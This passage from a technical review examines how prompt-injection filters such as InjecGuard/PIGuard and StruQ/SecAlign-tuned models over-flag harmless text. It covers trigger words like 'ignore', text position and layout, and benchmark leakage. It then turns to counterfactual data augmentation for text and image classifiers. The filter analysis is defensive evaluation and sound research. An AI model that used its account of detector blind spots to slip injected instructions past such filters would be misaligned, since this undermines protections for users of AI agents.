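The same model wrote the counterexamples and the test sentences, from the same prompt. InjecGuard could therefore have improved its score on NotInject partly by learning what harmless sentences from that model and prompt look like.

Harmless text from other sources gives a better idea of the effect than NotInject, whose sentences are similar to the counterexamples. The counterexamples removed 64% of the filter's errors on NotInject, but only 23% of its errors on other harmless text. On a set of difficult harmless examples from PINT, a benchmark by the company Lakera, they removed 27% of the errors, raising accuracy from 87.9% to 91.2%.

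The attack figures need a similar correction. They average two benchmarks, PINT and BIPIA, and the attacks in BIPIA are hidden in material such as e-mails and tables. ProtectAIv2 caught slightly more of the PINT attacks than InjecGuard did (88.5% to 86.4%) but far fewer of the BIPIA attacks (8.7% to 68.3%). InjecGuard's higher average therefore came entirely from BIPIA, and InjecGuard was trained on 1,116 examples from BIPIA's training half.

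*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presented the filter under a new name in July 2025. According to the filter's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, the name changed because of licensing issues. The reported improvement over the best existing model is 30.4% in the new abstract and 30.8% in the preprint. The preprint's figure is a relative gain in average accuracy over ProtectAIv2, from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points.

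### Cues other than words

A token-by-token repair can't remove cues that aren't tokens, such as a text's position in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for three kinds of cue in harmless inputs: position, trigger words and topic. Two of them, Hao Li and Chaowei Xiao, had also worked on PIGuard, but the team didn't test it.

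They studied five separate filters like those above, as well as chat models fine-tuned with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to ignore injected instructions. The results on position and topic come only from the fine-tuned chat models.

To test the effect of position, the team put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt and recorded how often the model failed to answer each. The table shows the results for questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

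| Tuned chat model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

"Refused" here covers any response from which the team couldn't extract an answer, including one that broke off early. The 90% for Llama 3 is also harder to interpret because its prompts put the second question in a separate input field, and StruQ trains a model to obey the instruction field and treat the other field as data. A model that skips a question there may be doing what its developers intended. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same instruction, so the Mistral figures are better evidence that position itself is the cue.

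Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When a prompt contained five questions, the untuned Mistral model kept answering through all five, while the version tuned with StruQ answered far less often from the second question on. Attacks in the training data usually come after a legitimate request, so a rule that treats whatever comes later as an attack would fit those data well.

The team tested the separate filters on ordinary harmless prompts, on NotInject sentences containing three trigger words, and on those same sentences with the trigger words deleted. The figures are the share of each set that each filter flagged.

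| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

This removal test was the missing check on the suspicion about "ignore". Deleting the words cut ProtectAIv2's false alarms by 30 points, which confirms the suspicion for that filter. It cut LakeraGuard's by only 11 points, so most of its false alarms on these sentences have another cause. One possible cause is the deletion itself, which leaves broken sentences that a filter might flag.

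LakeraGuard's figure is also odd because the service flagged only about 20% of the same sentences in 2024. The service or its settings may have changed since.

Li, Yu and colleagues write that a single trigger word raises refusals by 40 to 50%, but their published figures are for sentences with three trigger words, and only ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard show a rise of that size. The team asked the tuned chat models to judge whether each text was an attack, and trigger words raised their flagging rates less. Llama 3 with SecAlign flagged none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of the trigger-word sentences, while Mistral with SecAlign flagged almost nothing in either set.

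On three sets of exam questions, the tuned models were much less accurate on average than the untuned models. With StruQ, for example, Llama 3's average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8%. The team interprets this as poor generalisation to topics absent from the defence's training data. But three of the four averages for tuned models are within a tenth of a point of those from the experiment with two questions per prompt, so the apparent topic effect may largely be the position effect measured again.

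### Independent tests of PIGuard

In an early outside test of PIGuard, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (November 2025), Mozilla.ai ran a range of open filters on BIPIA's e-mails and tables. PIGuard caught 96% of the attacks in e-mails and 94% of those in tables, and was the only filter that did well on both.

PIGuard's precision in the same results is less favourable. It implies that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless examples, which Mozilla.ai took from a collection of ordinary prompts. That agrees with the preprint, in which InjecGuard wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless prompts from a related collection.

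Zhuowen Liu (2026), who had no part in InjecGuard, explains the good scores on BIPIA in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. He tested fifteen filters on the texts that an AI agent's tools return to it, such as transaction records and calendar entries, in two simulated environments, AgentDojo and τ-bench. He obtained harmless examples by replaying the correct tool calls with no attack present. To compare the filters fairly, he set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless texts in a given benchmark, and then counted the attacks it caught.

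| Filter | Harmless AgentDojo texts flagged at the usual threshold | BIPIA attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

At its usual threshold, PIGuard would have stopped 60% of AgentDojo's tasks, because one flagged text is enough to stop a task. The filter gave its highest possible score to a message that merely confirmed a password change.

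Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found the 1,116 BIPIA examples. None of them contained attacks from BIPIA's test half. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of documents, so Mozilla.ai's test, like the original one, measured performance on a type of input that PIGuard had trained on.

Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard detect that attack in a new context. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the texts that contained one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the texts that contained one of the other nine.

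Layout was also a cue. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's records and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it still caught about 74% of the attacks. Removing the markup from software documentation cut false alarms from 24.6% to 5.6%.

The 435 generated attacks may have contributed to this, since they added structured formats such as JSON and tables labeled "attack", with no generated harmless texts in the same formats. They can't fully explain it, because ProtectAIv2, from a different developer, flagged just as many of AgentDojo's harmless texts. Whatever the cause, testing a filter on single tokens would not reveal a cue that is a whole layout.

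Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar limit in filters they had fine-tuned. Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts built in the same style, but left many on prompts from public collections. A filter with an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test still flagged about a third of those public prompts. Neither adding more examples nor changing the threshold closed the gap. The public prompts all touch on security, so the rate on everyday traffic could be different.

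Some filters trained on generated data have done better. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, report that their retrained filter missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms on tests that account for an application's context, though these tests came from their own framework. Horizon-Labs did best in Liu's two agent environments. Its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training datasets he checked. The next round for PIGuard would need both harmless tool outputs and attacks in the formats that the filter misjudges, so that format no longer predicts the label. Shire and Kim leave open whether examples matched to the public prompts would have removed the remaining false alarms.

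## Does retraining on generated text make text classifiers more reliable?

Retraining on counterexamples usually makes a text classifier much better at handling similar counterexamples, but researchers disagree about whether it also helps on text from a new source. The prompt-injection filter InjecGuard, for example, improved much more on sentences like its new training data than on other harmless text.

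Almost any extra labelled text improves a classifier trained on a small dataset, so a fair test compares generated counterexamples with the same number of ordinary examples. If the invented company labelled 900 more customer messages, only about 45 would be conflict examples, whereas all 900 generated counterexamples would be. But the customer messages would cover more topics and phrasings, and this variety may matter more than the conflict examples for accuracy on new kinds of text.

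### Film reviews edited by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews with as few changes as possible. Each revision took around five minutes and cost $0.65. They trained classifiers on 1,707 of these reviews and one edited version of each, about 3,400 texts in all. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on 3,400 unedited reviews.

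The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that here used only the words in each review, not their order. The last three columns show accuracy on text from other sources.

| Classifier and training data | Original film reviews | Edited film reviews | Amazon reviews | Twitter posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unedited | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
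| BERT, half edited | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |
| SVM, unedited | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| SVM, half edited | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |

The large gains on edited film reviews are weak evidence of general reliability, because crowd workers edited the test reviews in the same way as the training reviews. The results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are more convincing. Across five kinds of classifier tested on each source, the half-edited training set gave the better result in 14 of 15 comparisons.

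The SVM's weights suggest why. After training on unedited reviews, it associated "romantic" with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. The workers had no reason to change these words, so once the edited versions were added, each word appeared about equally often with both labels and stopped predicting the label. Nobody had identified the words as cues beforehand.

The proportion of edited reviews also mattered. When the team added the 1,707 edits to 19,000 unedited reviews, the SVM's accuracy on edited reviews rose from 60.9% to 76.2%, well below the 87.3% it reached when half the training data were edits. The unedited reviews outnumbered the edits eleven to one, so most of the original correlations remained. BERT needed fewer edits. Its accuracy on edited reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9%, with no loss of accuracy on the original reviews.

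### Film reviews edited by a program

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) replaced the crowd workers with a program that swaps words for their opposites. The program first trains a simple classifier and lists the words with the largest weights. For each word, it looks for two texts with opposite labels that are nearly identical except for that word, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". A close match suggests that the word really expresses an opinion. The program then replaces the words that have close matches with antonyms throughout the training data and reverses the labels.

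In a set of Kindle book reviews, the word "free" was associated with negative ratings. The program turned "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" into a positive review by replacing "boring" with "interesting". This gave the classifier a positive example containing "free". After retraining on all the edits, the classifier had a weight of −0.92 on that word, up from −1.41.

The table shows results for a classifier whose only input is which words occur in a text. People edited the reviews in the "edited" columns by hand.

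| Edits added to the training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Kindle sentences, original | Kindle sentences, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Automatic, words chosen by the program | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Automatic, words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Made by crowd workers | 81.8% | 86.9% | not available | not available |

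People had to choose only 282 words for the film reviews, and the automatic edits then worked almost as well as the 1,707 edits made by hand. But the automatic edits reduced ordinary accuracy more than the handmade ones did. When Wang and Culotta cut the enlarged training sets back to their original size, accuracy changed by less than four points, so the extra data alone can't explain the gains.

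But only some of these gains come from weaker shortcuts. For the full-length film reviews, the classifier corrected earlier errors mainly by giving more weight to words such as "awful". For single sentences, giving less weight to irrelevant words mattered more. The experiment also included no test on reviews from another source.

### The same method on sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI. This gave 8,300 training pairs, about 1,700 original and 6,600 edited. The table compares BERT trained on these with BERT trained on 8,300 unedited pairs.

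| Training data | Original pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 unedited pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,700 originals and 6,600 edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |

The edits greatly improved accuracy on test pairs with an edited first sentence, but all three tests were based on SNLI. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) used the same 8,300 training pairs but tested on MNLI, which covers many other kinds of text. It fine-tuned RoBERTa 20 times on each training set and compared median results. The set with edits did no better than 8,300 unedited pairs, although it did better than the 1,700 originals alone.

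The two results are compatible. Edited pairs helped with other edited pairs and were better than no extra data, but ordinary pairs were at least as useful for new kinds of text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because edited pairs are less varied. The training set with edits contained about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited one, because an edited pair repeats most of its original.

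One test adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct answer unchanged. RoBERTa did worse on this test after training on all 8,300 pairs than after training on the 1,700 originals alone, so the 6,600 edited pairs had apparently strengthened its reliance on negation.

Edits also save little money if people write them. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers need about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. Language models have since made edits much cheaper, but lower cost doesn't make the edits more varied.

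### Why an edit protects only against what it leaves unchanged

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains these failures with a linear model. The same argument applies to the company's messages. Suppose two features make a message urgent, a current fault and a close deadline, and the word "immediately" is a shortcut. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for urgent and $-1$ for not urgent. Each feature equals $m_i y$ plus random noise of variance 1, where $m_i$ is the feature's strength. The strengths are 0.6 for the fault, 0.8 for the deadline and 1 for the word.

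A linear classifier fitted by least squares gives each feature that still predicts the label the weight

$$w_i = \frac{m_i}{1 + \sum_j m_j^2},$$

where the sum covers all the features that still predict the label. In the original data, all three do, and the word gets the largest weight.

Suppose an editor changes "the page is down" to "the page was down" in every urgent message and makes the opposite change in every other message, reversing the label each time. Every message then has a partner with the same deadline and the same use of "immediately" but the opposite label. Neither feature predicts the label any more, so the classifier ignores both. Removing its reliance on "immediately" was the goal, but the deadline was a legitimate sign of urgency.

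| Training data | Weight on fault | Weight on deadline | Weight on "immediately" | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.167 |
| With edits to fault and deadline | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| With edits to the fault only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.235 |
| With edits to the deadline only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.110 |

The error is the average squared difference between the classifier's scores and those of a classifier that uses both legitimate features correctly, measured on messages where "immediately" is unrelated to urgency. Compared with adding no edits, editing only the fault increases the error, while editing only the deadline, the stronger sign of urgency, reduces it.

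In general, suppose the squared strengths of the legitimate features add up to 1 and the shortcut's strength is also 1. Partial edits then do harm when the edited features account for less than half of that total. Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but solving the equations under their stated assumptions gives 0.5. The argument doesn't depend on the exact value.

They tested the prediction on RoBERTa with training sets of 1,400 sentence pairs. One set was unedited, and each of the others had 700 original pairs and 700 pairs edited in a single way. Each column of the table gives accuracy on one kind of edited test pair.

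| Training data | Words swapped | Words inserted | Quantities changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Half edits that swap words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Half edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Half edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on examples made by inserting words raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on examples with replaced phrases produced less narrow gains, probably because phrase replacements change meaning in many different ways.

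The harm did not appear on every task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the team replaced 683 of 9,427 training examples with edits that swapped words. Accuracy rose on all five kinds of edited test question, and by almost ten points on those with changed quantities. However, these questions all came from the same editing project. Adding more edited examples to the training data lowered the score on reading questions from another dataset.

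### How edits can strengthen a shortcut

Unlike the editor in the linear example, real editors often change the shortcut along with the label, for instance by adding "not" to create a contradiction. Joshi and He found that among pairs with a negation in the second sentence, contradictions made up an even larger share of the edited data than of the original data. They tested RoBERTa on MNLI pairs that have a negation in the second sentence but are not contradictions. Accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited pairs and 63.3% after training on the same number of unedited ones.

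Sen and colleagues reported a related problem in 2022, when training on edited data led to more false alarms in classifiers for sexism and hate speech. This could happen if editors mostly make hateful messages harmless by deleting the same few offensive terms. The classifier may then flag any message containing those terms, including messages that quote or condemn them. A balanced set of counterexamples would need to include harmless messages that keep the terms, like InjecGuard's harmless sentences with trigger words.

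Both problems come from edits that change one surface feature along with the label. The staff can detect this before training by computing the $z$-statistic on the edited messages alone, both for the shortcut they want to remove and for the words the edits add or delete most often.

### Do more varied edits help?

If narrow edits are the problem, a wider range of edits should help. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 sentence pairs, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more kinds of edit.

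In the experiments on sentence pairs, edited data gave better results on MNLI than unedited data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, unedited examples kept adding new features, while the workers kept making similar edits, so adding more edits did little to make up for their lack of variety.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. Their generator steers a text towards the opposite sentiment and can change much more than a few words, while keeping the result similar to the original. Training on these looser edits improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings they worked better than edits made by people. However, a looser edit changes more features at once, so it is less certain which difference the classifier learns from.

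### Generating new pairs and filtering out the shortcuts

A generator can also write entirely new examples. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI to produce new labeled sentence pairs. They then used RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same dataset, to remove pairs whose labels had low probability under the model.

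The next step, called z-filtering, removes pairs that would strengthen a shortcut. The program builds the new dataset in batches. Before adding each batch, it computes $z$ for each feature in a list and finds the features most strongly associated with each label. It rejects any new pair in which one of these features occurs with the label it is associated with. The list includes single words, two-word phrases, sentence length, word overlap and the prediction of a model given only the second sentence.

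At first, the filter rejected about 85% of the generated pairs because GPT-2 had learned SNLI's shortcuts. Adding its unfiltered output would have made the shortcuts stronger, so Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further to avoid the features that caused rejections.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test and on SNLI-hard, a subset that leaves out pairs a model can solve from the second sentence alone. The last row gives the results for a product of experts, the remedy that trains the main model alongside a simple model of the shortcut.

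| Training data and method | Training pairs | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,367 | 90.45% | 80.34% |
| Original and filtered generated pairs | 1,142,475 | 90.67% | 81.78% |
| Filtered original and filtered generated pairs | 927,906 | 88.08% | 82.82% |
| Original, with a product of experts | 549,367 | 90.11% | 82.15% |

The new datasets are about 1.7 and 2.1 times as large as the original, so these comparisons do not control for size. Keeping all the original pairs protected accuracy on the ordinary test but also kept their shortcuts. Filtering them as well gave a larger gain on the hard pairs but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by 2.4 points. The product of experts achieved most of that gain without new text, and ordinary accuracy fell much less. Combining the two approaches worked better on the hard pairs than either alone.

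The benefits were larger on other tests. Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 13.3 points on HANS, a challenge set that tests for syntactic shortcuts, and average gains of up to 4.2 points across a collection of adversarial tests. Their filter explicitly targeted word overlap, the shortcut that HANS exposes. The crowd workers' edits did not target it, and Huang and colleagues found accuracy below 3% on similar examples with every training set they tried.

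### Replacing examples instead of adding them

RAZOR rewrites the texts whose words and word positions differ most from those of other classes. Each accepted rewrite replaces its original and keeps the same label, so the number of training examples stays constant. Any improvement must therefore come from the changed text, not from additional examples.

Yang and colleagues tested retraining with generated text on NLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a classifier decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports or refutes a claim. False claims in FEVER often contain a negation, and the adversarial version of the test removes such clues. The table shows accuracy before and after GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote part of the training data.

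| Training data and test | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, ordinary test | 87.93% | 88.73% | 90.05% | 90.45% |
| FEVER, adversarial test | 64.10% | 66.66% | 66.99% | 69.21% |
| SNLI, tested on MNLI | 70.15% | 74.10% | 85.35% | 86.50% |
| MNLI, tested on SNLI | 83.05% | 84.75% | 90.30% | 91.45% |

Every result improved, including those on a different dataset, where Huang and colleagues had seen no benefit over unedited data. But most of the gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The largest gain, for BERT trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, is 3.95 points, and the scores before and after each have a reported spread of about three points. Yang and colleagues describe this gain as 5.63 points, but 5.63 is the relative increase in percent.

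The rewriting reduced the number of negations in a sample of FEVER claims by roughly 40%, although the program was not designed to look for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo might also have improved the data just by writing more clearly. To check this, the team used the same model but selected texts by their embeddings instead of their surface features. That version did worse on the ordinary FEVER test, so the choice of texts seems to matter as well as the rewriting.

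### Mixing in original data to prevent forgetting

Further training on counterexamples can make a classifier forget what it knew about ordinary text. Román Jaimes addressed this in the December 2025 experiment in which GPT-5 mini edited the first sentence of SNLI pairs. To choose the phrases to target, he modified local mutual information, which had ranked "in the" as the top sign of a contradiction. His version multiplies by the logarithm of the count instead of the count itself:

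$$\text{LF-LMI}(w,y) = \log n(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

Here $n(w,y)$ is the number of pairs with label $y$ that contain the phrase $w$. This ranks "nobody is" first and removes "in the" from the top of the list, since only 42% of the pairs containing it are contradictions.

GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, both had to approve each edit, which left 14,631 edited pairs and the same number of originals. Román Jaimes then continued training ELECTRA-Small, a small language model that he had already fine-tuned on all of SNLI. He trained one version on only these 29,262 pairs. For the other, he added 29,262 ordinary pairs, drawn afresh for each of the three passes through the data.

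| Training | Ordinary SNLI pairs | Original and edited version both right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edits and their originals | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Mixing in ordinary pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing the benefit of the edits. Part of the loss may have come from a shortage of neutral examples rather than from forgetting. The edited pairs are never neutral, so about one-sixth of the training set without ordinary pairs is labeled "neutral", compared with one-third of SNLI. A classifier trained on that set may have learned to answer "neutral" less often. Adding the ordinary pairs raises the share to about a quarter, which would also improve accuracy on the ordinary test.

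The 17.5-point gain in the last column is too large to be chance, given that the test had 468 originals and their edited versions. But GPT-5 mini wrote the edited versions for both training and testing, following the same instructions and targeting many of the same phrases. Román Jaimes tested only on SNLI and edited versions of it, so the experiment can't show whether the gain carries over to other text, which was Huang and colleagues' objection.

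### Have newer language models settled the disagreement?

Newer generators have made counterexamples easier to produce, but the central comparison still relies on old classifiers. Román Jaimes used ELECTRA-Small, which dates from 2020, and the 2025 study *Truth or Twist?* trained BERT, which is even older. Neither study tested, on text from another source, whether edited examples help more than an equal number of new, ordinary ones.

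Stronger classifiers may benefit less from training on edited text. When Joshi and He tested on MNLI, training on edited instead of unedited pairs changed BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. RAZOR also helped BERT more than RoBERTa when the models were trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI. A better pretrained model may already recognise the features the edits are meant to teach, and so gain more from the variety of ordinary text. Both comparisons involve only these two old models, so we can't tell from them how a current language model would respond.

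Much of the old disagreement also concerns edits that were not aimed at a particular shortcut. Crowd workers only had to edit a text so that its label reversed, and whether this weakened a cue depended on what they changed. Wu and colleagues, Román Jaimes and the InjecGuard team all measured associations first and then chose examples to counter them. The negative results from Huang and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against minimal edits as a general way to improve a classifier, but weaker evidence against using them to remove a shortcut that the developer has already identified.

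The company could test this with three training sets of 1,900 messages each. All would contain the original 1,000, and the other 900 would be new customer messages in the first set, balanced counterexamples in the second, and an even mix of the two in the third. The staff would train several classifiers on each set and test them on real conflict messages and on messages from a later month or a different web form. Redwood's results are a reason to include both tests, because its retrained classifier took longer to fool but missed just as many injuries in ordinary text.

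## Does retraining on generated images make image classifiers more reliable?

Retraining on generated images can greatly weaken an image classifier's reliance on a cue, but only if the generator changes the cue and someone labels the results correctly. Both are harder with images than with text. A program can delete "immediately" from a message and confirm that it is gone, but no simple operation changes the apparent sex of a face or the size of a cell without altering the rest of the picture.

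### How a classifier's gradient edits a picture

A counterfactual image is a realistic, slightly altered copy of a picture that the classifier labels differently from the original. LANCE makes its edits by changing a caption, without consulting the classifier. Another approach takes the direction of the edit from the classifier itself. If $f(x)_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to a target label $c$ for a picture $x$, the gradient of $f(x)_c$ indicates how to change each pixel to raise that probability. A program can take many small steps of size $\eta$ in this direction until the classifier's answer changes:

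$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)_c}{\partial x}.$$

The changed image often looks identical to the original. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, the score can change by 5.9, enough to raise the probability of a label from 5% to 95%. A person couldn't see this change, and so couldn't learn from it whether the classifier uses hair colour or sex.

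A generative model solves this by restricting the edit to realistic pictures. Let $g$ be a generator that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture $g(z)$. The program now changes $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(g(z))_c}{\partial z}.$$

The generator has learned to produce faces without faint computed noise, so the classifier's answer usually changes only when something visible changes. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) used a generator of this kind. Newer editors use a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. They pass the classifier's gradient through this denoising process, which suppresses changes that don't belong in a real picture.

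### Turning failed edits into training data

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). Its main example is a CelebA classifier that recognises blond hair partly by recognising women.

The program edits a photograph of a blond woman until the classifier labels it "not blond". Sometimes the edit changes the face to a man's and leaves the hair blond, whereas it would darken the hair if the classifier relied on hair colour. A teacher, either a person or another program, then restores the label "blond" because the hair hasn't changed. This adds a blond man to the training set, which lacked such examples.

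The full procedure repeats this for many pictures:

1. Take a training picture with label $y$ and choose a different target label.
2. Edit the picture until the classifier gives it the target label. The 2023 version continued until the classifier was 80% confident, because pictures on the borderline between two labels change little in training.
3. Show the original and the edited picture to the teacher, who decides whether the true class has changed.
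4. If it hasn't, add the edited picture to the training data with its original label $y$.
5. Retrain the classifier, record how many edits the teacher accepted, and start again with the new classifier.

The published descriptions differ on whether to train on edits that the teacher accepts, such as an image of a woman whose hair really has turned dark. The 2023 algorithm adds them with the new label. The main text of the 2025 article describes doing the same, but the algorithm printed in that article adds only the rejected edits. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), which uses the same procedure with a different generator, discards the accepted edits. The choice may not matter much, because the classifier already labels accepted edits correctly.

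Retraining on edited copies doesn't require anyone to name the cue or count the photographs in each of the four combinations of hair color and sex. If 980 of 1,000 photographs fit the shortcut and every edit changes only the person's sex, 980 of the edited copies will conflict with the shortcut and 20 will fit it. Together with the originals, this gives 1,000 of each. If retraining overcorrected and the classifier began to treat men as blond, the next round of edits should expose the reversed rule in the same way.

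### Results on five datasets

Bender and colleagues tested the method on five tasks:

| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Is the small square light or dark? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | A copyright tag in the corner |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | The hospital's scanner and stain |
| Follicles | How developed is the follicle? | Its size |

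For the first four, they used 1,000 images and set the correlation between cue and label to 0.96, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If this is an ordinary correlation coefficient and the classes are the same size, only about 20 of the 1,000 images were conflict examples.

The next table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, one for each combination of label and cue. A classifier that uses only the cue scores 50%. The two ClArC methods estimate the cue's direction in the model's internal representation. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the model for responding to it.

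| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond | Camelyon17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 52.1% | 53.0% | 77.5% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
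| Random edits by a diffusion model | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |

Random edits with the same diffusion model brought no improvement on three of the five tasks, so the benefit doesn't come just from having more images. CFKD's lead is 16 points on Square but only 1.6 points over last-layer retraining on Blond, where a different random seed might reverse it. An average over groups can also look good when the classifier does poorly on one of them.

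The comparison also favours the rival methods less than it seems to. Bender and colleagues gave them perfect labels for the cue and considered CFKD disadvantaged without these. But most of their experiments used an *oracle* teacher, a second network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation, which gave it information that neither CFKD's classifier nor the rivals had. In 2023, Bender and colleagues had themselves called the oracle unsuitable for practical use, since anyone with such a dataset should train the classifier on it directly. The table therefore shows what CFKD can achieve when a very good teacher judges the labels.

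CFKD's lead was largest where conflict examples were rarest. On Square and Smiling, it worked well with 1,000 images, whereas last-layer retraining and RR-ClArC needed more and still performed worse. As the correlation rose, the accuracy of those two methods fell sharply, while CFKD's stayed fairly stable. CFKD worked even at a correlation of 1, when the training set contains no conflict examples. Reweighting is impossible in that case, but a generator can still create conflict examples, for instance by removing the copyright tag from a smiling face.

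CFKD also helped when the cue and the label were unrelated. Bender and colleagues suggest that it removed other, unknown shortcuts. But the oracle had been trained on more data, so the classifier may just have benefited from the oracle's extra training.

The gains were much smaller for pretrained models. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised a network trained from scratch from 55.3% to 78.7%. It raised UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, from 67.9% to 70.6% when the whole model was fine-tuned, and from 70.6% to 75.2% when only a last layer on top of it was trained. Developers who fine-tune a pretrained classifier should expect gains closer to these than to the 43 points on Square.

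### Counting follicles in rat ovaries

The method began with a problem at the chemical company BASF. To test whether a chemical harms fertility, laboratories count the follicles in the ovaries of treated rats' female offspring. Follicles are the small structures in which egg cells develop. Laboratories have to distinguish *primordial* follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg, from *growing* ones, which have more. Counting by hand takes trained staff a long time.

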